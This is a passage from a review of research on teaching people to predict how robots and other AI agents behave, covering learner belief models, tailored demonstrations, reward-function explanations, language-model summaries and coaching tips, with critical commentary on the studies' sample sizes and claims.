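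Tracking beliefs becomes harder when several people watch the same lesson. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an emergency team that must quickly learn how a supply robot behaves after an earthquake. The members see the same demonstrations but give different test answers. The program can choose the next demonstration for the member who knows least, the member who knows most, or the team as a whole. For the team, it can combine the answers into either the beliefs that all members share or the beliefs that at least one member holds.

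In simulations of 300 three-person teams, Jayaraman and colleagues found that teaching the team together took 7.7 rounds on average, compared with 17.1 for teaching the members one after another. Teaching them together saves the teaching program time, although each member taught alone needed only about 5.7 rounds. The choice of whom to teach made no significant difference overall, but teams of slow learners ended up knowing more when the program focused on one member, and teams of fast learners when it used the team's combined beliefs. The simulated learners updated their beliefs with the same kind of particle filter that the program used to track them, so its estimates of their beliefs were more accurate than they would be with real people.

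### Studying mistakes on purpose

Feedback corrects only the mistakes a learner makes. A teacher can also present a mistake deliberately and ask the learner to find it. Rithika Narayan tested this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis written in May 2025 that appeared online in August 2026. The idea comes from mathematics teaching. In one study, pupils explained and corrected wrong answers based on common misconceptions, such as thinking that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. They did better on a delayed test than pupils who worked through the problems as usual.

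For each test, Narayan chose the incorrect route that reflected the most common misconception in Lee and colleagues' data. On one grid, most people who made a mistake sent the robot through mud on its way to the package, as if crossing mud were less than twice as bad as taking an action.

The 39 participants all saw the same fixed series of demonstrations, with tests and feedback along the way. On each test, 14 only predicted the robot's route, and 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning. The other 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Everyone took a final test straight after the lesson, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. Earlier studies in this line of research had no delayed test, so they could not show whether people remembered what they had learned.

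Narayan expected the group that corrected wrong routes to predict best, retain the most and find the tests most informative, but also to find the lesson most taxing. The data supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or in regret on either test, with p-values from 0.53 to 0.93. They also gave similar ratings of how informative and how taxing the lesson was. Some participants wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have put in the effort the method requires.

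Retention did not differ significantly between the groups, whether measured by the change in correct routes between the two tests (p = 0.59) or by the change in regret (p = 0.23). The average number of correct routes did rise in both groups that wrote explanations and fall in the group that did not. However, five of the 13 people who had only explained their own reasoning did not return for the second test, so that group's average is based on eight people and is especially uncertain.

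The thesis's abstract says the findings suggest that studying wrong routes and explaining one's reasoning improve retention, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. The study is too small to show such an improvement or rule it out. Narayan estimates that an adequate test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Even with a clear result, the study would not have tested Lee and colleagues' full loop, because nobody received remedial demonstrations chosen for their own mistakes.

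The written explanations are also evidence of how people reason about an agent. Two coders sorted 363 of them into categories and agreed on 78% of those that both had read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 referred mainly to rewards and costs, for example saying that a charger was too far away to be worthwhile. Four mostly restated the task or its instructions, three mostly described how confident or confused they felt, and two mostly imitated earlier examples. One of the two wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." The remaining person fitted none of these categories.

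The 15 people who reasoned about rewards and costs predicted the robot better than most of the others, both immediately and a day later. The abstract presents this as established, but the comparison groups had between one and four people, and Narayan reports no significance test for the difference. Effort could also explain it, since people who tried harder may have both written fuller explanations and drawn better routes. Being asked for reasons could have led some participants to think about costs, so fewer people may reason this way unprompted.

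## Should the lesson be tailored, or the learner ask the questions?

The closed-loop program from 2024 adapts its demonstrations to each person's mistakes, but the person still can't choose what to see. A first responder might prefer to ask what the rescue robot would do if the fire were next to the pond. Qian and Unhelkar use terms from education research to distinguish direct instruction, in which the teacher chooses what to show, from indirect instruction, in which the learner picks a situation and the program shows what the agent does there.

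Direct instruction works well only if the program has a good idea of what the learner believes. Indirect instruction depends on learners knowing where their own knowledge is weak, and a responder who has never wondered whether the robot avoids water will not ask about the pond.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether people learn better from instruction or from exploring for themselves. In *Teaching Versus Active Learning*, Yang and Shafto (2017) say a main obstacle to settling this is that the teaching methods studies compare are hard to describe and control. This is less of a problem when people are learning about an agent's behaviour, because a program delivers every instruction.

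### A list of possible beliefs

Qian and Unhelkar's program, AI Teacher, offers both kinds of instruction. Its learner model is a list of candidate policies that the learner might attribute to the agent, such as the rescue robot fetching the patient first. Each candidate e has a probability b(e). When the learner sees the agent take action a in state s, the program updates this probability by Bayes' rule:

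b′(e) ∝ π_e(a | s) × b(e)

The factor π_e(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s if candidate e were correct. If the robot drives past the patient to reach the fire, the probability of the patient-first candidate falls to zero.

Qian and Unhelkar made the list by shuffling the robot's true reward weights among the features and computing the best policy for each arrangement. They used 24 to 32 candidates per robot.

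Choosing a lesson then becomes a step-by-step decision task of its own. The state is the learner's current belief, an action is an instruction, and the reward is the learner's expected knowledge:

Σ b′(e) × K_e

K_e is the share of states in which candidate e predicts the agent's action correctly. If the learner is undecided between the true policy and one that agrees with it in 60% of states, the expected knowledge is 0.8.

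Earlier methods pick the best next example without looking ahead, which can waste some of the few examples allowed. Suppose six wrong candidates remain and there is time for two instructions. The first instruction would rule out candidates 1 to 4, the second would rule out 1, 2 and 5, and the third would rule out 3, 4 and 6. A greedy program starts with the first because it rules out the most, but one wrong candidate is left after its second choice. A program that plans both steps chooses the second and third instructions, which rule out all six.

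AI Teacher plans ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It builds a tree in which each branch is an instruction and each node is the belief that would result. It simulates how the lesson might continue from a node, passes the result back up the tree, and spends more time on the branches that have done best so far.

In indirect instruction, the learner moves the robot or changes the landmarks on screen, then asks what the robot would do. The program also sets quiz questions without giving feedback, but the learner can check an answer by recreating the situation.

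### Three robots, 25 instructions each

Qian and Unhelkar tested these options with 24 people from Rice University, most of whom had no experience with robots. Everyone learned about three simulated robots in the same order: the rescue robot, one that drove around a room with five numbered doors, and one that picked waste off a conveyor belt. Each person learned about one robot by direct instruction, another by only asking questions, and another by a mix of the two in whatever balance they chose. The direct lessons used Huang and colleagues' method, which had done best among the existing methods in simulations.

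For each robot, people had up to 25 instructions, each showing the robot's action in one state. They then predicted its action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives. On average, they got 75% of the predictions right.

The mixture led to better predictions than direct instruction for all three robots. The paper highlights the recycling robot, where people averaged 90% with the mixture and 68% with direct instruction. But only eight people learned about each robot with each method, and across all the robots the teaching method had no significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or rankings (p = 0.22).

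The comparison also changes two things at once, because people who used the mixture could ask questions and also got their direct instructions from AI Teacher instead of the older method. Any real advantage could therefore come from better-chosen examples rather than from asking questions. A group taught only by AI Teacher's direct instructions would have separated the two effects.

People who could only ask questions did about as well as people who used the mixture of questions and planned examples. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that learners may know what they are missing better than the program can predict. If so, the program's examples added little to what people learned by asking, at least for robots whose whole environment fits on a screen.

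Of the 24 participants, 92% rated asking questions as important for their learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of instruction and the freedom to choose how much of each. One said that people who couldn't ask questions might click through the teacher's examples without paying attention.

### Why 400 states were harder than 80,000

Many participants found the robot in the room with the doors the hardest to understand, even though that task has only 400 states and the recycling task has about 80,000. The robot enters the nearest odd-numbered door and avoids even-numbered doors and patched areas of the floor, which is an unusual set of rules to guess. It also sometimes drives backwards, where people may expect it to turn round first.

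The recycling robot has many more states because every combination of items on the belt is a separate state. A learner who works out which items the robot prefers and which parts of the belt it cannot reach can predict its action in most states. The number of states matters to a program that stores an action for each one, but a person only has to find the right rule. Qian and Unhelkar conclude that difficulty also depends on how familiar the behaviour is.

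Practice may have contributed, since the recycling robot always came last, but it does not explain why the robot in the room also seemed harder than the rescue robot, which came first.

The learner model could not predict this difficulty because its candidates differed only in the robot's objective, such as which doors it preferred, and the program assumed that the robot would pursue each objective in the most efficient way. No choice of weights gives a robot that heads for the right door but will not reverse.

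### Finding out what a person believes

AI Teacher gives everyone the same direct instructions because it starts each lesson with the same assumptions about the learner. Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), which Qian and colleagues presented in 2024, starts by asking questions. Like AI Teacher, it uses a list of candidate policies, but it estimates which of them each person has in mind.

The program shows a state and asks what the robot will do there. It picks the state whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about the person's belief, measured by entropy:

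choose s to minimise H(h | a; s)

Here h is the candidate the person has in mind, and a is the answer they might give. Entropy is zero when the program gives one candidate a probability of 1, and one bit when it gives two candidates a probability of 1/2 each.

Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to a worker believing the delivery robot's mud penalty is one action, 25% to three and 25% to five. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. It can ask about a patch of mud with any of three detours.

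| Question | Who would predict a detour? | Expected uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detour adds 2 actions | A worker who believes 3 or 5 | 0.5 bits |
| Detour adds 4 actions | A worker who believes 5 | 0.69 bits |
| Detour adds 6 actions | Nobody | 1.5 bits |

The program would first ask the worker about the two-action detour. If the worker predicts that the robot will go round, the program would then ask about the four-action detour.

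After a quiz of several questions, the program finds the candidate that best explains all the answers and gives it more weight. With the settings that Qian and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to

new b(π) = ⅔ × old b(π) + (⅓ if π best explains the quiz, otherwise 0)

A single quiz therefore cannot make the program certain, which makes sense because people may guess or change their minds.

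PPS also allows for the possibility that a person misunderstands a demonstration. It assumes that the person takes it in with probability p, called the probability of comprehension, and otherwise learns nothing:

b(π | demonstration) = p × (belief after Bayes' rule) + (1 − p) × (belief before)

Suppose a worker considers mud penalties of one, three and five equally likely, and then sees the robot take a two-action detour. A perfect learner would rule out a penalty of one. If p is 0.5, the program still gives that penalty a probability of 17% and may show the same point again. If p is 0.9, the probability falls to 3%.

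The program starts with p at 0.5 and then sets it to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly. This measure is rough because a wrong answer may reflect a mistaken idea the person had before the lesson, so the program could treat a quick learner as a slow one.

Finally, PPS picks the demonstrations that most raise the probability of the true policy. It has to do this while the person waits, so it uses greedy selection instead of AI Teacher's tree search.

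Coarser tailoring would need less information from each person. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Soni that sorts past users into types and learns which explanations work for each type. For a new user, the program only has to identify the type, but it can then miss anything unusual about that person.

### Does a personal summary teach more?

In simulations, PPS estimated a learner's belief acceptably after about three quizzes of four questions each. Qian and colleagues then tested this online with 33 people. They told each person something about the robot's goals that matched a candidate on the list, so that they would know the right answer, and checked whether the program could detect it from three quizzes.

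For the rescue robot, the program found the matching candidate for 12 of the 33 people. For another seven, it chose a policy that gives the same action as the matching one in 96% of states. For a robot in a room with five doors, it found the matching candidate for only two people and a nearly identical one for 12 more. Two policies this similar differ in only about 14 of the room's 400 states, so only answers about those states can show which of the two a person has in mind. Confusing them does little harm unless those few states matter to the user.

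The program may not have caused all the errors. People's own answers matched what they had been told on only 6 of 12 questions for the room and 9 of 12 for the rescue robot. Some people may not have been paying attention, or may have understood the goal but been unable to work out each move, so their answers don't reliably show what they believed.

The second study tested whether tailoring improves learning. In the laboratory, 30 students, 15 in each group, learned from the same six demonstrations how each of two robots behaved. They then heard that a software update might have changed the robot. Updates are a realistic case for tailoring, since owners of an updated robot need to unlearn specific things.

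Every student saw three demonstrations of the new behaviour, answered two short quizzes and saw three more demonstrations. PPS used the quiz answers to choose demonstrations for one group but not for the other. Afterwards, students predicted actions, decided what they would do as the robot's partner, and ranked the robot's objectives.

Students given tailored demonstrations scored 86% on the questions about objectives for the robot in the room, against 71% for the other group, and 88% against 77% for the rescue robot. They also did better on the questions about individual actions. Qian and colleagues call the improvement on objectives significant, but they report neither a statistical test nor the spread of the scores. The averages also fit groups of 13 better than groups of 15, so the analysis may have left some students out.

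These differences are promising, but a small study could produce them by chance. The tailored group also saw demonstrations from a wider range of positions in the room, and the demonstrations differed from student to student. Qian and colleagues take this variety as a sign that tailoring worked, but it doesn't show whether the demonstrations helped because they suited each student. A stricter test would give each student in the comparison group a lesson that PPS had tailored to someone else.

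### Asking a physical robot

A simulation can answer only the questions its designers foresaw. A physical robot can encounter things its program can't describe, and its users need to know what happens then. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) let people question both simulated and physical versions of a robot that sorts coloured blocks into two bins. The robot picks up tall blocks before small ones and, among blocks of the same height, red before green.

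The robot first uses its cameras to estimate which block is in each of six places, then applies its policy to that estimate. Its mistakes can come from either the estimate or the policy. AI Teacher chose examples from the roughly 80,000 arrangements of blocks that the robot can represent. Learners could add their own examples. One put a shoe on the table, and another tried a pack of gum and some markers, all green, to see whether the robot would treat them as green blocks. AI Teacher could not have chosen these examples because its list of states does not include shoes or gum.

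After a pilot with six people, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 24. One group used only the simulation, and the other could also use the physical robot. The test included ordinary arrangements of blocks and 15 unexpected situations, such as unfamiliar objects, two objects in one place or different lighting.

| Training | Ordinary situations | Unexpected situations | Average learning time |
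|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 97% | 75% | 3.4 minutes |
| Simulation and physical robot | 100% | 81% | 13.5 minutes |

For ordinary situations, the simulation alone was almost enough, even though people saw fewer than one in a thousand of the possible arrangements. In unexpected situations, the group with the physical robot answered about one more of the 15 questions correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). That group also spent four times as long learning, so even a clear advantage might have come from the extra time.

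Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people without the physical robot guessed correctly that it would ignore objects it did not recognize. The physical robot would be more useful if its failures were harder to guess, such as mistaking a green marker for a block. Participants still rated the physical robot 6.2 out of 7 for importance and considered it as important as the simulation.

### One lesson for several people

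When a team shares a lesson, the program can tailor it to what all the members believe or to what at least one of them believes. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues call these the common belief and the joint belief in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*.

Each member's test answers make some reward functions more likely and others less likely. The program computes the common belief by multiplying the effects of everyone's answers, so a reward function stays likely only if it fits all the answers. To compute the joint belief, the program scores each reward function using only the answers of the member it fits best.

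Suppose three workers are asked to predict whether the delivery robot will cross a patch of mud to avoid a four-action detour. Two correctly say it will, so they put the mud penalty at four actions or less. The third expects the detour, which implies a penalty of four or more. The joint belief covers both ranges, while the common belief covers only their overlap, a penalty of exactly four. When so little overlap remains, the program leaves out the answers that conflict with the majority.

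This solves the mathematical problem by ignoring the third worker's mistake when choosing the next demonstration, even though that worker most needs help. The lesson still stays on the same point until every member has learned it, so the third worker is not left behind.

The joint belief, by contrast, covers more possibilities, so the program considers a wider variety of routes that someone might expect. In the later simulations by Jayaraman and colleagues, demonstrations based on the joint belief conveyed the most information, and those based on the most knowledgeable member's belief conveyed the least.

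One-to-one teaching took longer than teaching the team together, as the researchers had expected, but the simulated learners did not end up knowing more, which they had also expected. These learners placed 59% of their belief on correct reward functions, compared with 64% after group teaching, and the difference was not significant. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that group lessons sacrifice knowledge for speed.

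The simulated team members started with the same knowledge and differed only in how fast they learned, so their beliefs diverged during the lesson. They also could not talk to each other, whereas a real team member who understood a demonstration might explain it to the others. In the earlier paper, the researchers planned an online study with people that would aim for 80% of full knowledge. In the later paper, the researchers were still planning a study with people.

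### When the person's belief is not on the list

AI Teacher and PPS can find only the misunderstandings that their designers listed. Suppose AI Teacher had to explain the delivery robot to a worker who already knows which features are good and bad for it. Only two ways of arranging the weights −3, 3.5 and −1 have the right signs. The true reward function gives −3 for mud and −1 for an action, and the other swaps these two weights. A single two-action detour round mud rules out the second function, so the program counts the policy as learned. The worker may still think that mud is as bad as ten actions, and expect the robot to go round every barrier it meets.

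Quizzes might not expose the problem. A worker might think that the robot prefers the upper side of the grid and doesn't care about mud. PPS would find the mud penalty that best explains this worker's answers, even if it explains them badly, and shift a third of its probability to that penalty. If the same penalty fit best in three quizzes, the program would assign about 70% probability to a belief that the worker never had.

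*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) shows how much harm such errors can do in a simpler task, sorting things into two categories. The learner starts with a probability for each possible rule and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the rule. The learning rate η is 1 for a learner who discards a rule after one contradiction, and close to 0 for one who barely lowers the rule's probability.

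If the teacher is wrong only about the starting probabilities, the damage is limited. Suppose the teacher aims for an error rate of ε, and its estimate of each starting probability is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high. The learner's final error is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If the teacher aims for 5% and its estimates are off by up to half in either direction, the error is at most 15%. But leaving a belief off the list is the same as giving it a probability of zero, which makes δ₁ equal to 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. The error therefore stays bounded even if the teacher is quite wrong about how likely a misunderstanding is, as long as that misunderstanding is on its list.

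Errors about the learning rate, η, are more serious. If the teacher believes η is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, it expects two contradictions to reduce a wrong rule to 1% of its starting weight, but 81% remains. Devidze and colleagues prove that for an error in η of any size, there are tasks in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. In their experiments, this happened mainly because the teacher stopped too early. They recommend ending a lesson when the learner's measured progress is good enough, instead of when the model predicts it should be.

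Testing on new situations would also help when the learner's belief is not among the program's candidates. If the candidates repeatedly fail to explain the learner's answers well, the program could at least stop relying on its estimate and show a wider range of the robot's behaviour. PPS already has the information to do this, because it calculates how well each candidate fits a quiz.

The two studies of PPS could not show how often people's real beliefs are missing from the list. In the first, the researchers gave people a belief that was on it, and in the second, everyone had just learned the robot's old behaviour from the same demonstrations. Qian and colleagues think their results suggest that assuming a person's belief is on the list is not a strong assumption, but they accept that it may fail in practice. AI Teacher also improved the knowledge of simulated learners even when its model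 of them was wrong, though the researchers had designed those learners too.

Qian and Unhelkar describe two better sources of candidates than shuffled weights. Designers could interview future users, whose ideas would be realistic but hard to express mathematically. They could also ask users to steer the robot the way they think it would behave, and have a program learn a policy from those demonstrations. This would capture expectations such as that the robot never drives backwards, but might require more data than users are willing to provide.

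Learners who can ask their own questions do not depend on the list in the same way. The worker who thinks the robot prefers the upper side can put the mud on a grid where the only detour is below, and see that the robot still goes around it. A program could also infer something about the worker's theory from the question, but AI Teacher updates its estimate only from the action that the worker then sees.

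## Should the instruction be a demonstration, a sentence or the reward function itself?

The delivery robot's reward function contains only three numbers: −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each action. A program with access to these numbers could show them to people directly. In 2022, Lee and colleagues instead told people which features mattered and used demonstrations to convey roughly how much. Whether demonstrations are worth the extra effort depends on what people can do with the numbers.

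### Why not hand over the reward function?

Suppose a worker has memorised the three weights and has to predict the robot's route across a new grid with three reasonable routes.

| Route | Actions | Patches of mud | Recharges | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 2 | No | −14 |
| Clear of mud | 12 | 0 | No | −12 |
| Past the charger | 12 | 1 | Yes | −11.5 |

The robot goes past the charger. A worker who knows every weight exactly but compares only the first two routes will expect it to take the clear one. The card does nothing to prevent this planning mistake. An open six-by-six grid has 252 shortest routes between opposite corners, not counting detours, so people have to spot the serious candidates by eye. A demonstration shows them a route that the robot has already worked out. When Qian and colleagues described a robot's goal to people in words, many still could not predict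 its actions.

Some features are also hard to express in terms users understand. A passenger may not know what a certain weight on acceleration means for the ride, and the size of that weight depends on the units used to measure acceleration. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, address a similar problem for an indoor robot designed to avoid intruding on people. The robot's program adds up penalties for entering private areas, but the total has no clear meaning, so they give users counts instead, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

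Long lists of weights cause a further difficulty, which Sanneman and Shah studied in experiments.

### What happens when people are told the reward

Sanneman and Shah argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people can teach a robot their preferences faster if they can see where its reward function is still wrong. These teachers need to know about the function's weights as well as the behaviour those weights produce.

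*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) sorts explanations by the type of reward information they provide. It then compares a broad range of them in experiments with people, using reward functions with different numbers of features and several tests of understanding.

Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features. But people understood less and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew, and explanations that gave all or nearly all of the information also raised workload. Abstractions, which simplify the reward function, helped people understand it better than every other approach except direct information. With complex reward functions, abstractions also lowered workload, and people rated them more highly. For example, if the delivery robot had separate weights for mud, gravel,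 sand and wet grass, an abstraction might combine them into a single weight for rough ground.

These results are the best argument for stating the reward directly, but part of the advantage may come from what the tests measured. Someone who has just read the reward weights can repeat them without being able to use them to plan a route.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed four measures of agreement between a person and an agent and found two underlying components that help describe this gap. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment is how closely their behaviour matches. The worker with the card has perfect feature alignment with the delivery robot but still predicts the wrong route.

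Sanneman's experiments also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. The results suggest a trade-off between complete information and workload. A first responder during an emergency has less attention for ten reward weights than an engineer at a desk. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user. An abstraction that gave all rough ground a single weight would mislead a worker if the robot avoided mud but crossed gravel freely.

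### Showing the route the robot rejected

Sukkerd and colleagues keep the numbers but add the alternatives that a person would otherwise have to find. Their robot delivers packages in a building while trying to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion. For each objective i, the program looks for another plan that does better on that objective and as well as possible on the rest:

choose π′ to minimise Σ k_j J_j(π′) over the other objectives j, subject to J_i(π′) ≤ θ_i

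Here J_j is the expected total for objective j, such as minutes of travel, and k_j is its weight. The target θ_i is lower than what the robot's own plan achieves. If it were only slightly lower, the alternative might be almost the same as the plan and explain little. The program therefore targets a clear improvement but allows a smaller one if necessary.

It then fills in a sentence template. For the delivery robot, the explanation might be, "I could save two steps by driving through the mud. I decided not to, because the saving is not worth crossing a patch." Someone watching a demonstration of the detour would have to infer this comparison.

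To test the method, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the data from 99. Each person received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available by those priorities. In half of the scenarios it was not. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and could use a calculator. Only 50 of the 99 also saw the alternatives, one to three per plan.

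The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high for people who saw the alternatives (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also says these people were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect. The table converts the paper's regression results into probabilities for a typical participant and question.

| | Plan and its numbers | Plus alternatives |
|---|---|---|
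| The robot's plan is the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better plan exists | 44% | 75% |

When people saw no alternative plans, they did slightly worse than guessing if a better plan existed, and they were no less confident than when the robot's plan was the best. They knew all the weights they needed and could calculate the plan's total cost, so they lacked a better plan to compare it with. This is strong evidence that knowing the weights is not enough to judge whether a plan is the best.

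The study provides less evidence about prediction, because participants didn't have to work out a route on a new map. The program had already found the alternatives, and participants only had to add up their costs. They were also probably better at the arithmetic than most users would be, since they had passed a test on using such priorities and had completed at least 50,000 tasks on the recruitment platform.

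### A summary written by a language model

Words can also describe the policy instead of the objective. *From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, which uses a large language model to summarize what an agent tends to do.

1. Run the agent repeatedly, 50 times in the simpler tasks, and record its observations, actions and rewards.
2. Turn each step into text with a set of rules. A caption might read that the agent faces a locked door, has a key to its left and moves forward.
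3. Give the language model a description of the task, the captions and instructions for a short summary. If there is too much text for the model to read at once, have it summarise the parts and then summarise the summaries.
4. Generate several candidate summaries and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Rank them by their distance from the average and keep the one in the middle of the ranking, as a compromise between general and specific.

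In one task, an agent must find a key and unlock a door. One version of the agent can see only a three-by-three area. According to the summary, it keeps to the right-hand wall and goes straight until it meets an obstacle. Someone watching a video would see the same turns but would have to work out the rule themselves.

Six graduate students in reinforcement learning research checked SySLLM's summaries of eight agents. Three of them watched two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summary. The researchers then compared the students' summaries with SySLLM's point by point, counting partial matches as half. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of what the students had written. The students also judged the points in SySLLM's summaries that they had not mentioned, and by the same scoring, 84% of the summaries' content was correct. All three students rejected the claim that one agent frequently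 checks for walls.

A summary that experts rate highly can still mislead someone who wants to predict what an agent will do. One of the eight agents chose its actions at random in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Its summary described a "poor survival strategy" and "predictable behavior". The agent did consistently badly, but it had no strategy, and nobody could have predicted its next action. This summary still received the highest score for correctness, 93%. SySLLM used GPT-4 Turbo, so a version with a newer, more capable model might make fewer such mistakes.

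### Preferred, but no better for recognising the agent

The researchers then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and diverse video clips. They recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 192. Each person watched two minutes of one agent looking for the key, then rated SySLLM's text summary and a highlights video of that agent. The text scored higher on all eight questions, including those on clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

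In a second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, with no significant difference between them.

| Agent described | p-value for the difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 0.39 |

For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident than people who saw the highlights (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. If text raises confidence without raising accuracy, users could rely on an agent they don't understand.

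The procedure may have strengthened the preference for text. Participants had already watched the agent for two minutes before they rated the summaries, so more video added little, while the text gave them an interpretation. An earlier version of *From Actions to Words* reports that some liked that the text explained why the agent behaved as it did. One noted that understanding the video depended on their own view, "which is subjective". But the language model also had to infer the agent's reasons, using a record of observations, actions and rewards.

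Recognising one of three very different agents is also much easier than predicting what an agent will do next. The study did not test prediction, so it doesn't show whether text or video prepares people better for new situations.

### Correcting a mistaken objective

A teacher can pick the one sentence a particular person needs instead of trying to summarize everything. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), built a robot that does this while working with someone on a shared task. The aim is for the person to do the task better, and predicting the robot matters only as far as it helps with that.

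Their method, called RARE, assumes people plan well but may not know part of the reward function. Suppose a trainee steers the delivery robot by remote control and always drives past the chargers, even when one is a single step off the route. This would make sense if the trainee thought recharging was worth nothing. The program would find this explanation and choose what to say in three steps.

1. Compute the best policy for every version of the reward function with some parts missing, and find the version that best explains the person's actions.
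2. Simulate how the task would end if the person continued to follow that version.
3. Add each missing part in turn, simulate again, and tell the person about the part that would improve the result most.

The program speaks up only if it expects the benefit to outweigh the interruption.

Tabrez and colleagues had 26 people from a university work with the robot to fill a six-by-six board with coloured blocks. The rules resembled those of Sudoku. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch. If someone was about to place a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot warned them. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, while for the other it also named the rule they would eventually have to break.

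Eight of the ten games with bare warnings ended in failure, compared with two of the ten where the warnings came with reasons. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for these counts, but the researchers had not expected this result or planned to test it. People who ignored a bare warning wrote that they had not trusted it. One complained that the robot "did not give details regarding the wrong step".

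The experiment is better evidence for giving reasons than for the theory behind RARE. Participants had learned the rules beforehand and solved short puzzles to show they knew them, so their mistakes were more likely to come from not looking far enough ahead than from missing part of the reward function. The robot's sentence may have helped because it described a consequence they had not foreseen, much like the alternatives in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues.

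RARE also models only gaps in people's knowledge, so it would not detect a trainee who believes in a penalty that does not exist. The number of versions doubles with each added part of the reward function, from 8 for three parts to more than a billion for 30. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to make this kind of coaching several orders of magnitude faster and usable on much larger tasks.

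### Choosing one tip for everyone

A program can also use records of many people's mistakes to choose which sentence to show. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) does this to improve performance, as RARE does, in a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and tries to finish four burgers in the fewest steps.

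Each tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The program picks the one with the highest value of

average over past games of Σ Q\*(s, a_tip)

The sum runs over the states s that past players reached. Q\* is the total reward that follows from an action if the player makes the best choices afterwards, and a_tip is the tip's action where the tip applies and the player's own action everywhere else. A tip scores well if it replaces mistakes that are common and lose a lot of reward. HIGHLIGHTS also uses action values, but it doesn't use data on what people already do. The formula assumes that players who follow the tip will reach roughly the same states as before, which Bastani and colleagues found to be a reasonable approximation.

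The researchers first recorded 355 people playing without tips. New players then received the program's tip, the tip earlier players had recommended most often, a tip based on the most frequent differences from perfect play, or no tip. In the easier version, with 1,317 players, the program's tip was that the chef should never plate. In the harder version, with 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds and the program's tip was "Server should cook twice".

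| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a perfect game | 20 | 34 |
| Average steps in the last round with the program's tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Perfect last rounds with the program's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect last rounds in the other groups | 24–29% | Under 1% |

Players given the program's tip beat all three other groups in both versions, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harder version, players given the tip based on frequent differences did worse than those given no tip, because the tip concerned plating at the end of the game, when little could still change. The experienced players recommended that the server cook once, which was the right idea but did not go far enough.

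This experiment is much larger than any of those on teaching people about robots, and it shows that one short sentence can help if a program chooses it well. However, people followed the experienced players' advice more often than the program's, probably because the server cooks slowly, which made the program's better tip seem wrong. They followed the program's tip more as they played, and some worked out further improvements that it did not mention.

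A designer could use a similar calculation to choose sentences for people who need to predict an agent. The designer would collect wrong predictions about the delivery robot and look for the rule that removes the most regret. If most people overestimate how far the robot will go to avoid mud, the rule might be that the robot never takes four extra steps to avoid a single patch. Like the kitchen tips, such a rule requires almost no planning but covers only the situations it describes, so it wouldn't help people predict what the robot does at a barrier three patches deep.

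### When telling works better than showing

The studies so far used either words or demonstrations chosen by a program, or compared quite different kinds of summary. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words with demonstrations directly, using people as both teachers and learners. Learners moved a character around a screen and collected objects, some of which added a point and some of which took one away. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

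The rule for which objects were good had three levels of complexity. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. A more complex rule might be that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners taught in words knew more about the objects' values afterwards than learners who saw demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. Similarly, a worker who watches the delivery robot might conclude that it avoids mud, and miss that it does so only when the detour is short.

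In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours or shapes. Their messages became much less useful, because they could only write things like "first 3 positive". Their demonstrations were as useful as before.

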